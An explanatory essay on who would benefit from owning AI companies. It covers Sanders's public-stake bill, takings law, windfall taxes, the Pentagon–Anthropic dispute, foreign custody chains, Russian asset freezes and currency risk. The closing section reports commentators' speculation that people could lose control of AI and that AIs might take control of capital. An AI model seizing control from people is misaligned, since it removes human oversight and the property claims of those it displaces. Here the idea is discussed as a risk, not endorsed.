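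This matching rule makes selling new shares expensive for existing private owners. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it privately owned, and sells new shares for $10 billion. The company is then worth $110 billion, and the state must own half, or $55 billion. The new investors own $10 billion, so the old private owners have $45 billion instead of $50 billion. They lose half of whatever the company raises, unless it earns an exceptional return on the money. Developers would have a strong reason to borrow instead, which would add lenders who must be paid before shareholders.

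A windfall tax works differently because it takes nothing in bad years. If the yearly profit is $P$ and the state takes 70 percent of everything above a threshold $T$, the owners keep the fraction

$$\frac{T + 0.3(P-T)}{P}$$

The table uses a $50 billion threshold and leaves out ordinary corporate tax. The third row shows the profit Anthropic would need in ten years to justify its first-day price.

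| Yearly profit | Kept under a 5% stake | Kept under a 50% stake | Kept under a 70% windfall tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| $227 billion | 95% | 50% | 45% |
| $1 trillion | 95% | 50% | 33.5% |

The tax costs owners more than the 50 percent stake once profit exceeds $175 billion, 3.5 times the threshold. It therefore hurts people who bought AI shares to profit from an extreme boom the most, including those who wanted insurance against losing their wages. In the competitive AI scenario, few developers would reach the threshold, but the state would still own half of every company under Sanders's plan.

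The bill would also give the state half the votes, because the state would receive half of every class of share, apparently including the special classes through which Anthropic's founders and trustees control the company. A seven-member commission would appoint as many directors as the state's shares allowed. These directors could put workers, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Private shareholders would keep a claim on half the profits, but the company might try less hard to make a profit.

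Some governments have used a "golden share", which gives the state a veto over certain company decisions but no share of the profits. The US government has one at U.S. Steel. Shareholders keep the same fraction of the dividends, but the state can block a merger or factory closure that would have raised those dividends.

### What the US Constitution protects

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, which courts usually measure by the property's market value. The dispute over Sanders's bill is whether it would be a taking or a tax, because the government owes no compensation for a tax.

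*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation whatever Congress calls it. It says that if that were allowed, Congress could also take over someone's house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights. The post also cites the Supreme Court's ruling that New York had taken a landlord's property by requiring space on the roof for a cable box.

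Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state returned to Chesapeake Bay for new oysters to grow on. The case supports the idea that a tax need not be in cash. But Maryland took only a tenth of the packers' empty shells, a much smaller demand than half of a company and its votes.

The bill is also vulnerable under the Constitution's rule that Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would make a tax on owning shares almost unworkable. The bill tries to avoid this rule by describing the levy as an excise tax on AI activity. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on the foreign earnings of US-owned companies but expressly left open whether Congress could tax wealth. Shareholders would sue, and the outcome is uncertain.

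If a Fifth Amendment challenge succeeded, the government would have to return the shares or pay for them. Sanders's office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion, more than the federal government collects in taxes in a year.

A president could not seize AI companies by order alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June that Truman had no such power without authority from Congress, and the companies got their mills back. Because the ruling limited only the president's power, it would not stop Congress from nationalizing AI companies and compensating their owners.

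The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents the more limited power to require companies to accept defense orders and fill them first, and to direct scarce materials where the government needs them. A president could use it to move a developer's computing power from private customers to the military. The government would pay for what it ordered, but perhaps less than those customers would have. The act doesn't authorize anyone to take a company's shares. It once let presidents requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953.

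Owners have much less protection against regulation. A rule that makes a company less valuable is usually not a taking, even if shareholders lose billions. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) discusses an exception that could matter to developers, which is rules that force them to publish trade secrets. xAI has sued California over a law that requires information about training data. An order to publish a model's trained parameters would be a stronger case for a taking, since it could destroy the developer's lead overnight.

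Congress could also treat AI developers like electric utilities and limit what they earn. Suppose a developer has $250 billion of invested capital and regulators let it earn 10 percent a year on that capital. Its annual profit would be $25 billion, however much its models were worth to customers. At 20 times profit, the company would be worth $500 billion, 71 percent less than Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. Avi-Yonah (2026) suggests in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that such regulation may be necessary, and notes that American states once applied it to ice plants, stockyards and milk. The courts require regulators to allow a fair return on invested capital, but shareholders who paid a price that assumed monopoly profits would lose most of their money.

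### Nationalization with compensation

When Britain nationalized its coal industry, it compensated the owners with government bonds. The government took over about 800 colliery companies on January 1, 1947. A tribunal had valued their mines at about £165 million.

The bonds turned a residual claim into a fixed one. British prices then rose roughly sixfold in thirty years, so the principal of a bond held throughout lost about five-sixths of its purchasing power. An owner who sold the bonds early and bought shares in other companies could have done far better. The former owners also escaped coal's long decline, when the state covered many of the losses.

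If a government nationalized an AI developer, the owners' compensation would depend heavily on the valuation date. Suppose the government buys the company for its current market value of $2 trillion, and it would have been worth $10 trillion five years later. Even with full compensation, the owners would receive only a fifth of what their shares would have been worth by then. They could reinvest in chipmakers or an index fund, but if the state had bought all the leading developers, they could not buy comparable shares.

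The price could also reflect the threat of nationalization. If investors see a 20 percent chance that the state will take half of a company without payment, they will pay about 10 percent less for the shares. A government that then bought the company at its market price would pay less because of its own threats.

### Wartime taxes and the Windfall Clause

The US taxed excess profits in both world wars and during the Korean War. In the Second World War the rate reached 95 percent. A company could define its normal profit by what it had earned in the late 1930s or by a set return on its capital, and the tax applied to profit above that level. Total federal taxes on a company's income could not exceed 80 percent of that income.

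A young AI developer would have no earlier profits to use as a baseline, so it would have to calculate its normal profit as a return on capital. The wartime law allowed the largest companies a return of about 5 percent. On $250 billion of capital that is $12.5 billion, so nearly all of a $227 billion profit would count as excess. The cap on the tax would leave the owners about a fifth of the profit, or $45 billion.

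Congress repealed the tax at the end of 1945. Shareholders had lost several years of income but still owned the companies, so they regained their full claim on later profits. A windfall tax on AI might last longer, because the loss of wages that justified it could be permanent.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes a voluntary version. An AI company would sign a contract, long before it had any extraordinary profits, to give away part of them if they ever reached a certain fraction of world output. In the paper's example, the company would give away none of its profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent of output, and half of anything above that.

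With world output at $120 trillion, a company that had promised to share very large profits would give away about $1 billion if it earned $227 billion, and $171 billion if it earned $2 trillion. In the second case, its owners would keep more than 91 percent. Signing such a promise early costs little, because most companies will never earn so much, and it might win public goodwill.

A company that signed the Windfall Clause could get out of it by moving profits into a subsidiary, or by renegotiating once the sums became large. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, a similar but much stricter commitment, lasted only from 2019 to 2025. The clause will therefore probably cost owners very little unless a government makes it binding, which would turn it into a tax.

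### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can reduce what a company's owners receive without owning any of the company. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

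When Anthropic did not give in, Hegseth chose the supply-chain label, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand.

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue. The larger danger was that military contractors, which include many of the biggest US companies, would have to stop working with Anthropic. Because a developer's payments for computing power are largely fixed, even a modest loss of customers can wipe out its profit. Shareholders would have a weak claim to compensation, because the government would have taken none of their property.

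In a later dispute over export controls, the executive branch forced Anthropic to abruptly take its Fable model offline. Bearer-Friend and Polcz use this episode to argue that companies would be safer with a public stake set by law than relying on a president's informal favor. Their argument assumes the government would stop making other demands once it had the shares, but nothing in Sanders's bill would require it to stop. Anthropic's revenue still grew very fast in 2026, so these disputes did its owners little lasting damage.

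### For and against public ownership

Supporters of public ownership argue that the public helped make AI, since developers trained their models on people's books, code and conversations, often without permission. The Volokh Conspiracy post replies that nearly everything people make relies on earlier knowledge, so the argument would justify taking almost any property. It also says that if developers broke copyright law, damages should go to the writers and artists, not the Treasury. Both replies are strong, but if AI leaves most people without wages, the case for public ownership doesn't depend on whether the public helped make it.

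Shares also have a practical advantage over an income tax. A company can report a large profit to its shareholders and none to the tax authorities, but a state that owns shares gains along with the other owners. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker's observation that the US corporate tax already resembles a 21 percent partnership, because the state takes that share of profits and lets companies deduct losses from later profits. Baker would replace the tax with shares, while Sanders would keep the tax and add the shares.

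But the shares may produce little cash. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the fund could pay out 5 percent of its value a year, or more than $1,000 per person. That comes to $350 billion a year. To cover that with dividends, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year, because private shareholders own the other half of the shares and would receive the same amount. Anthropic currently pays no dividends.

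Avi-Yonah concludes that the state would have to sell shares and would eventually run out of them. If the fund sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 percent in a decade. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the fund could sell shares regularly and remain influential, and could also borrow against its shares.

Supporters want the public to get voting rights as well as income from its shares, so that elected governments have some say in how AI changes work and public life. Wilkins and Tucker point out that European governments own parts of Volkswagen and Renault. Opponents worry about who would cast the votes, and one asks progressives in the Volokh Conspiracy post whether they want someone like Trump to control the industry. Sanders's commission would have members from both parties, and a president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect, but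 the president would still appoint them.

A state that owns AI companies also has a conflict of interest. DeHaven observes that it regulates them, buys from them and can prosecute them. It would lose money by doing any of this strictly. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a $60 billion stake, 2 percent of a $3 trillion company, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Private shareholders may welcome this, but for anyone who wants the state to slow down a dangerous model, it is one of the best arguments against public ownership.

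Competition could suffer too. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that Sanders's bill would slow innovation, and the bill's sales threshold supports that view. A startup would owe half its equity once its AI sales passed $200 million, so founders nearing that point would do better to stop growing or sell their technology. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competing companies, but an owner of half of every developer would still have little to gain from a price war between them.

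Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's goals but think there are better ways to reach them than taking company stock. (The first author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) A tax on high profits would raise money without giving the state a reason to protect any one company's share price, but it would give the public no shareholder votes.

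### Whether capital would escape

Owners could try to avoid these measures by investing elsewhere. Critics of Sanders's bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies abroad. Trammell and Patel give a reason to expect any tax on capital in a fully automated economy to have a similar effect.

Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but reinvests all the income in the other country. If each country starts with one unit of capital and the return is $i$ a year, the low-tax country has $2(1+i)^t - 1$ units after $t$ years. It has twice as much as the high-tax country when $(1+i)^t = 1.5$.

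| Yearly return on capital | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years |
| 10% | 4.3 years |
| 30% | 1.5 years |
| 100% | 7 months |

At a return of 30 percent, 13 percent of the investor's capital would be in the high-tax country after five years. If the country had doubled its tax rate, it would collect only about half as much as at the old rate. These figures assume that machines last forever. If computing equipment loses 90 percent of its value in five years, an owner who stops replacing it in a country would have little capital left there by the end of that period.

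Full automation would also remove one of the main reasons to keep capital in rich countries, their skilled workers. Robot factories could operate in empty regions, at sea or in space. Tax havens are weak today because they have few people, so larger countries can easily threaten them. Trammell and Patel think that a country that attracted enough automated capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined, and then no one could threaten it. They conclude that taxing capital heavily would require international agreement, which would be more necessary and harder to reach than it is now.

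The argument is convincing for a yearly tax that one country imposes on new investment, but much weaker for a one-time levy on existing assets. If the state takes half of Anthropic's shares before investors expect it, building the next data center in Norway would not recover them. Companies might move abroad while Congress debated, but Sanders's bill would generally treat a company that moved as American if its old shareholders still owned more than half of it or its managers stayed in the US. The exception is a company with substantial business in its new country. The rule would not apply to researchers who left to found a new company abroad.

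A government can also tax people instead of machines. Trammell and Patel themselves note that people care far more about where they live than about where their capital is. The US taxes its citizens on income from anywhere in the world, and it taxes many rich people who give up citizenship on their unrealized gains. An American with robot factories in orbit would still owe tax on the income, though the government would have to find the factories to collect it. A country could also tax AI services bought by customers there, wherever the servers are.

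Owners cannot move land or ore deposits abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing these assets does not reduce their supply. But the tax cannot raise more than the assets earn, and natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income. Grid connections and chip plants are nearly as hard to move for now. Capital would therefore be easier to tax in the early years of a boom, while power and chips are scarce, than after robots could build everything anywhere. Governments that waited for the largest fortunes to appear might find them harder to tax.

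### Which investors would lose most

Founders and employees of AI developers have the most to lose from a compulsory stake. Much of their wealth is in one company, they would lose control as well as money, and the matching rule would apply to every share that employees had earned but not yet received. Outside investors who own a single developer would also lose half of their holding, but they could have spread the risk. Owners of specialized AI chipmakers and data centers would lose half too, although many may think their holdings are safer than a developer's.

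The owner of a diversified company loses less. If the AI business makes up a fifth of the parent's value, a 50 percent levy on that business costs the parent's shareholders 10 percent. An S&P 500 fund would also lose about 10 percent if large technology companies make up 40 percent of it and AI businesses covered by the bill account for half of those companies' value.

Many small investors would gain on paper. A $7 trillion fund is worth about $20,600 per American, so a person gains unless they own more than about $41,000 of the covered shares. For someone who owns covered shares only through that S&P 500 fund, the break-even holding is about $206,000. But these investors would lose property they can sell and get a payment that a later Congress could reduce.

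Lenders would lose nothing directly from a new share issue, because it doesn't change what the company owes them. A windfall tax wouldn't reduce their interest either, since companies normally deduct interest before calculating profit. Holders of government bonds might gain, because the state would have more income to pay them. Foreign shareholders would lose the most relative to their holdings, since they would lose the same half as Americans but receive none of the payments.

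## Foreign holders: custody, currency and capital controls

Nearly all the leading AI developers are in the United States or China, while almost four-fifths of the world's people live elsewhere. To own part of these companies, most people have to rely on institutions abroad and on governments they can't vote for.

A saver in São Paulo, for example, can go to the local stock exchange and buy units of a Brazilian iShares fund that follows the S&P 500. Legally the fund is an open condominium, a pool that its investors own jointly, and it invests in units of another index fund, according to BlackRock. In the fund's accounts, iShares names BNP Paribas's Brazilian bank as the administrator. The saver's claim on a US company then passes through all of these links:

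| Link | What it does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local broker | Buys and sells the fund units | Bankruptcy or fraud |
| Depository of the Brazilian exchange | Records who owns the units | Sanctions on the depository |
| Brazilian fund | Owns units of a US fund | Errors, or a halt to withdrawals |
| The Brazilian fund's custodian | Keeps those units in an account abroad | Bankruptcy, or missing securities |
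| US fund and its custodian | Own and look after the shares | The same |
| US central securities depository | Records which banks and brokers hold the shares | An order to block an account |
| Company register | Lists the legal shareholder | The saver's name isn't on it |
| Brazilian government | Lets money leave and return | Capital controls, taxes |
| US government | Lets foreigners own shares and collect dividends | Sanctions, taxes |

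Brazilians can also buy depositary receipts, which a local institution issues against securities abroad, according to a BlackRock guide. That institution replaces the fund in the chain.

### What the saver owns if a link fails

Investors hold most US shares in "street name", which means the company's register lists an intermediary as the shareholder. This is usually Cede & Co., which acts for the US central depository. Banks and brokers keep their own records of which investors the shares belong to.

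Under US commercial law, an investor who holds shares through intermediaries owns part of the pool of securities that their own broker or custodian keeps for its customers. If the broker goes bankrupt, its ordinary creditors can't take the pool. But if the broker holds only 900 of the 1,000 shares credited to its customers, each customer gets 90 percent of their shares, unless insurance covers the rest.

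In the saver's case, the customer at the US end is a fund. The saver owns part of the Brazilian fund and generally has no direct claim on the US depository or the companies. If the local broker fails, the saver can probably move the units to another one, because the Brazilian depository records each investor by name. A failure abroad can take much longer to resolve. After the London arm of Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, some clients waited years to get back securities they legally owned.

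FINRA's *Know the Facts About Direct Registered Shares* describes a shorter chain, in which the company's register lists the investor by name. This removes the broker but can expose a foreigner to US estate tax, which takes up to 40 percent of the value of US shares above $60,000 when the owner dies. Units of a Brazilian fund generally avoid that tax.

### How Russian savers lost access to foreign shares

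Before 2022, Russians could buy shares in Apple or Alibaba through a phone app. According to DW, Russia's National Settlement Depository was only an intermediary, and two European depositories, Euroclear in Belgium and Clearstream in Luxembourg, held most of the securities. In June 2022 the EU sanctioned the Russian depository. The European depositories could not identify the investors behind its account, so they blocked everything in it.

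The asset freeze hit more than 5 million private investors, according to Russian central bank figures cited in *Collateral Damage* (Starostina, 2025). They had about $14 billion in blocked securities. Some were citizens of Ukraine or Kazakhstan who had used Russian brokers. Chinese shares were frozen too, because they were held through the same European depositories.

An investor who isn't under sanctions can apply for a license to recover the securities, but a European lawyer may charge up to €100,000, and most of the 233,000 affected clients of one large broker had less than $1,200 blocked. The Nemtsov Foundation's *How EU Sanctions on Russians Financial Infrastructure Captured Unsanctioned private Capital* (2025) estimates that about 55 investors have succeeded and around 3.5 million are still locked out.

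The saver in São Paulo could face the same problem without doing anything wrong. If the US put a Brazilian depository or custodian under sanctions, everyone who held US shares through it could lose access to them.

### The Russian state's reserves

Western governments also froze $280 billion to $300 billion of the Russian state's reserves. About €210 billion of this is in the EU, according to *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (Euronews, 2026), and most of that is at Euroclear. Euroclear held €204 billion of frozen Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (Мамаев, 2026).

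Much of Russia's money at Euroclear was in bonds that have since matured, leaving cash. The cash earned €5 billion of interest in 2025, and Euroclear has passed about €8 billion to the EU since 2024. Russia still has a legal claim to the principal but receives none of this income, so its claim would shrink quickly relative to output in a boom.

The EU used to renew its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets by unanimous vote. In December 2025 it adopted a regulation under an emergency clause that needs only a qualified majority (Mayer Brown, 2025). The bank is challenging the regulation in an EU court (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026).

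EU leaders have so far stopped short of taking the principal of Russia's frozen assets. At their December 2025 summit, Belgium persuaded them to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the market instead (The Brussels Times, *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda*, 2026). The European Commission has since resumed work on the idea, and one option is to move the assets into a separate EU entity (The Insider, *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion*, 2026). The Dutch foreign ministry conceded that there had been no progress, the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported on December 3 (Фенин, *Вести счеты*, 2026).

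Belgium worries about who would pay if Russia won compensation. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) puts the company's core capital at about €9.2 billion, less than a twentieth of the frozen assets. A Moscow court has already ruled for Russia's central bank, though Euroclear doesn't recognize the court's authority.

Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, says international investors have begun to doubt the rule of law in the EU, according to Коммерсантъ's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026). Euroclear's results don't show them leaving. It held more than €45 trillion of clients' assets in mid-2026, including a record €4.5 trillion in funds. Investors may react differently if the EU confiscates the Russian assets it has frozen.

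### What happened to Western owners of Russian shares

Russia responded with its own controls. When a Russian company pays a dividend to an owner from an "unfriendly" country, the money goes into a type-C account. The owner can spend it only on Russian taxes, government bonds and fees, according to Euromaidan Press' *How did Sberbank’s record dividend end up frozen for Western shareholders?* (2026). Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, put about a quarter of its 2024 dividend into these accounts. A draft law would let the state seize the balances.

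The rules can change within weeks. Russia extended the restrictions to foreigners' bank deposits in June 2026, and on August 4 President Vladimir Putin exempted individuals and the Russian-registered branches of foreign companies, according to Reuters' *Putin lifts recent deposit restrictions from foreign nationals, firms' Russia-based branches*.

Many Western investors held depositary receipts instead of shares. In January 2026 they couldn't convert the receipts into shares, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), and under earlier rules they lost any dividend they hadn't claimed within three years. A Moscow court has sided with one investor who demanded a conversion, but dividends on the shares would still go into a type-C account.

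Investors on the two sides can trade on a small scale. Foreigners may use type-C money to buy securities in Europe that Russians can't access, up to 100,000 rubles (just over $1,000) per Russian investor. About 1.5 million Russians have recovered something this way. A Russian government commission must approve each transaction, according to The Star's *Russia allows transfers from foreigners' blocked accounts as part of asset swaps* (2025).

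Index investors lost out too when the index provider MSCI removed Russian shares from its emerging-market indexes in March 2022 at a price of effectively zero. By 2023 most large Western investment firms privately saw no hope of getting their money back, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Foreign investors believe they’ll never be able to access the cash* (2023).

A country that traps foreign money may find it hard to attract more. Russia created new accounts with a guarantee against freezing, but had received no applications for them by September 2025, according to The Moscow Times (2025). The US has a reason to treat foreign shareholders well if it fears losing new investment, but that reason would be much weaker if AI made the US rich enough to finance its growth from its own profits.

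### How foreigners hold Chinese technology firms

China restricts foreign ownership of internet companies, so many of them use a structure called a variable interest entity. Foreigners buy shares in a holding company, usually registered in the Cayman Islands. The holding company owns a subsidiary in China, which signs contracts with the company that holds the Chinese licenses. Chinese citizens, often the founders, legally own the licensed company, but the contracts give the subsidiary its profits and control over it.

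A foreign shareholder therefore has a residual claim on the Cayman company, which has only a contractual claim on part of the business. If the Chinese owners broke the contracts, a Chinese court would have to decide whether to enforce an arrangement designed to get around Chinese ownership rules.

In 2011 Yahoo, which owned about 43 percent of Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba's payment business, Alipay, had moved to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma said Chinese licensing rules required the move. Alibaba's foreign shareholders later negotiated compensation.

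In July 2021 the Chinese government ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become nonprofits, and barred foreigners from investing in them, even through contracts. Shares in two of the largest, TAL and New Oriental, lost roughly 90 percent of their value in about five months.

China has tolerated these structures for more than two decades, and since 2023 its rules have given companies that use them a formal route to list abroad. But the government could withdraw that permission if it came to see foreign stakes in AI companies as a security risk, and foreigners would then have little legal protection.

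### A US tax on investors from disfavored countries

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a tax bill containing section 899, which targeted residents of countries whose taxes the US considered unfair. It would have raised US tax on their interest and dividends, according to Winston & Strawn. The increase could have reached 20 percentage points and applied to individuals, companies and state funds, according to TRT World's *What is Section 899, Trump’s ‘revenge tax’ that nearly reshaped global investment*.

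Congress dropped the provision after other rich countries agreed in June to exempt US companies from parts of a global minimum tax, as Linklaters' *Section 899 Targeting “Unfair Foreign Taxes” To Be Removed* (2025) explains. President Trump signed the bill without it on July 4.

The US already takes 30 percent of the dividends that US companies pay to a Brazilian fund, because the two countries have no income tax treaty. With a dividend yield of 1.2 percent, raising the tax to 50 percent would cost the saver about an extra 0.24 percent of the holding each year. It would cost much more at the 11 percent yield in the index-fund boom example. There, reinvesting dividends for ten years gives an owner 2.6 times as many shares if the dividends are untaxed, 2.0 times as many with a 30 percent tax, and 1.6 times as many with a 50 percent tax. Companies could soften the effect by buying back shares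 instead of paying dividends, since the US generally doesn't tax foreigners' gains from selling shares.

Section 899 would have reduced foreign investment in the US, according to a forecast by congressional tax analysts reported in Alvarez & Marsal's *G7 PILLAR 2 STATEMENT* (2025), but Congress was still willing to consider it. An older law, section 891, already lets a president double US taxes on the citizens and companies of countries that discriminate against Americans. Three days after Trump signed the bill, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Tax Policy Update* (2025) raised the possibility that he would use section 891.

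### How a dollar return becomes a return in reais

The saver's fund owns assets priced in dollars, but the saver buys food and pays rent in reais. If $r_\$$ is the return in dollars and $e$ is the number of reais a dollar buys, the return in reais is

$$r_{\text{reais}} = (1 + r_\$) \times \frac{e_1}{e_0} - 1$$

In the first half of 2025, the S&P 500 returned about 6 percent in dollars, including dividends. Over the same months, the dollar fell from about 6.19 to 5.46 reais. The return in reais was therefore

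$$1.06 \times \frac{5.46}{6.19} - 1 \approx -6.5\%$$

The dollar's rise against the real helped Brazilian owners of US shares over a longer period. A dollar bought about 1.6 reais in mid-2011 and more than 6 in late 2024, while Brazilian prices only a little more than doubled.

The saver also has to allow for inflation at home. Suppose US shares triple in dollars over ten years, the dollar loses half its value against the real, and Brazilian prices rise by half. The holding is worth 1.5 times as many reais but buys no more than it did at the start.

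### Whether the AI leader's currency would rise

If AI raises US interest rates and profits, foreigners will need dollars to invest in the US, which will push the dollar up. They will also need dollars to buy US AI services. In past booms, rising productivity in export industries pulled up wages in the rest of the economy, so haircuts and restaurant meals became more expensive and the currency's inflation-adjusted value rose. Economists call this the Balassa-Samuelson effect.

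Full automation could remove the Balassa-Samuelson effect, the tendency of local services such as haircuts to be more expensive in more productive countries, because wages would no longer rise with productivity and machines might provide those services too. A large supply of cheap US goods and services could also lower US prices relative to prices elsewhere. The dollar would be weaker still if Chinese or open-weight models took customers from US developers, or if building data centers required huge imports of equipment. If the US central bank let inflation rise, each dollar would buy less both in the US and abroad.

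Higher US interest rates may lift the dollar at first, but investors would then expect it to fall. Suppose safe bonds pay 11 percent in the US and 6 percent in Brazil. Investors who care only about expected return will hold both only if they expect the dollar to fall about 4.5 percent a year. If the dollar is to return to its original level after ten years, it has to jump nearly 60 percent at the start. People who owned dollar assets before the jump get that gain, while later buyers face a decade of currency losses. If safe rates stayed low during the boom, the dollar wouldn't get this lift.

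The direction of the dollar is therefore uncertain, but in an extreme boom it would probably matter less than owning the right shares. If a share rose tenfold in dollars and the dollar lost half its value against the real, the share would still be worth five times as many reais to a Brazilian owner.

### When the saver's own government closes the door

The saver's government may also restrict how much money can leave the country, and it would have the strongest reason to do so when US assets looked most attractive. If everyone in Brazil tried to buy US AI shares, the real would fall and local companies would find it harder to raise money. Keeping savings at home would protect the currency and the tax base, but it could prevent citizens from getting a claim on AI output.

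In May 2025 Brazil's government announced a 3.5 percent tax on money that local funds sent abroad, then withdrew it within hours after investors objected. From late 2019 until April 2025, individuals in Argentina could buy at most $200 a month at the official exchange rate.

The saver's home government can also control money returning from abroad. Suppose the saver's fund receives $1,000 when a dollar sells for 8 reais on the open market, but the central bank requires the fund to sell its dollars at an official rate of 5. The saver gets 5,000 reais instead of 8,000, a loss of 37.5 percent, even if the fund, the custodian and the US government have all met their obligations.

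### Why the stakes rise without catch-up growth

Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing machines and techniques that make their workers more productive. A country with one-sixth the income per person of another catches up in about 90 years if it grows two percentage points faster each year. Trammell cites Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), who argue that this catching up will end when capital can replace labor. Countries' relative incomes would then stay roughly proportional to their starting capital per person, so the sixfold gap would remain.

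Foreign shares could then be one of the few ways for people in a country without AI firms to benefit from the boom, and savers who lost them could no longer rebuild their savings from wages.

Natural resources would help only some countries. Trammell notes that US companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the region's oil. But natural resources earn only a small part of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's. A state could buy AI shares for its citizens, but foreign governments can easily freeze state holdings, as they did with Russia's reserves.

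Savers elsewhere could also be caught between the US and China, the two rival countries where AI firms are concentrated. The US might, for example, refuse to deal with a custodian that served Chinese military companies, and China might punish a custodian that stopped serving them. Brazilian banks faced a similar conflict in 2025. In July the US placed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge. Another judge then ruled that foreign measures had no automatic force in Brazil, so banks risked breaking one country's rules by following the other's. The US lifted the sanctions in December.

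Russia could at least retaliate, because Western investors owned valuable assets there. Brazil could threaten foreign-owned mines and factories, but a country with few foreign-owned assets would have little to bargain with. Its savers would depend on the goodwill of the US and China, or on those countries' wish to attract more money.

### What spreading across countries can protect

Suppose each of two custody chains has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. A saver who uses only one has an 18 percent chance of losing access to everything within 20 years. If the risks are independent, splitting the assets equally between the two chains lowers that chance to about 3 percent, but raises the chance of losing access to at least half from 18 to 33 percent. The average loss is the same in both cases.

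Splitting savings between a Brazilian fund and an Irish fund protects a Brazilian saver only from risks that the funds don't share. Two such funds that own US shares use different local institutions, so the failure of a Brazilian depository would affect only the Brazilian fund. The Irish fund also pays 15 percent US tax on dividends instead of 30 percent. But it may depend on Euroclear. A US windfall tax or government stake would reduce the value of both funds' shares, and sanctions on Brazilian citizens could reach the saver through either fund.

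Owning shares in both US and Chinese companies gives some protection if one country confiscates foreigners' shares or falls behind in AI. It gives less protection against a conflict between the two countries, which could damage both holdings at once. A war over Taiwan would also hurt chip shares almost everywhere.

Holding assets at home avoids foreign custodians and exchange-rate risk, but it also gives up most of the saver's claim on AI profits. Still, a saver who kept a year's living expenses in Brazil would not have to sell foreign shares during a freeze or when the dollar was low. Someone who might emigrate could keep some money in the country they would move to. About 40 percent of the investors in the Nemtsov Foundation's survey no longer lived in Russia, yet their securities remained blocked because they had bought them through Russian institutions.

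## Whether property rights would be enforced at all

A saver whose foreign shares are frozen can at least go to court, because the governments involved still recognize ownership. But some people who write about AI think transformative AI could leave no one willing to enforce any kind of claim.

### The objection

Owning any asset, even land or gold, depends on registers, courts or police. States have protected ordinary people's property partly because they needed those people. Trammell and Ho describe how this may have worked. After the Industrial Revolution, employers needed literate workers in cities, who could more easily organize and strike for political rights. Governments also needed soldiers and wages to tax.

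AI could remove all of these needs. If machines do the work and the fighting, and taxes come from data centers, a government could lose most citizens' support and still function. It might keep protecting their savings, but they could not make it do so. Even without a law confiscating them, their shares could become worthless if courts stopped hearing small shareholders' complaints.

A government that doesn't need its people won't necessarily abandon them. Kuwait's government gets most of its revenue from oil and depends little on its citizens' work or taxes, yet it supports them generously. In Equatorial Guinea, oil enriched the ruling family while most people stayed poor. But both governments still need human soldiers and police, so these cases test only part of the objection.

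The technology writer Ben Thompson replies to *Capital in the 22nd Century* in his Stratechery article *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd that AI could learn to do everything yet stay under human control and the property law of 2025. It seems more realistic to him that people would lose control of it. If they kept control and goods became abundant, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably. He also asks whether owning robots matters once everyone's material desires are met. It would matter if the people who controlled the robots could stop supplying everyone else.

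In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel tacitly assume that people will remain the main owners of capital and that others will respect their property forever, even if they own whole galaxies. Trammell and Patel call for heavy taxes on wealth, which Mowshowitz regards as the mild form of not respecting property. If voters kept control, Mowshowitz would expect them to tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. Otherwise, whoever had taken control, most likely the AIs, would decide.

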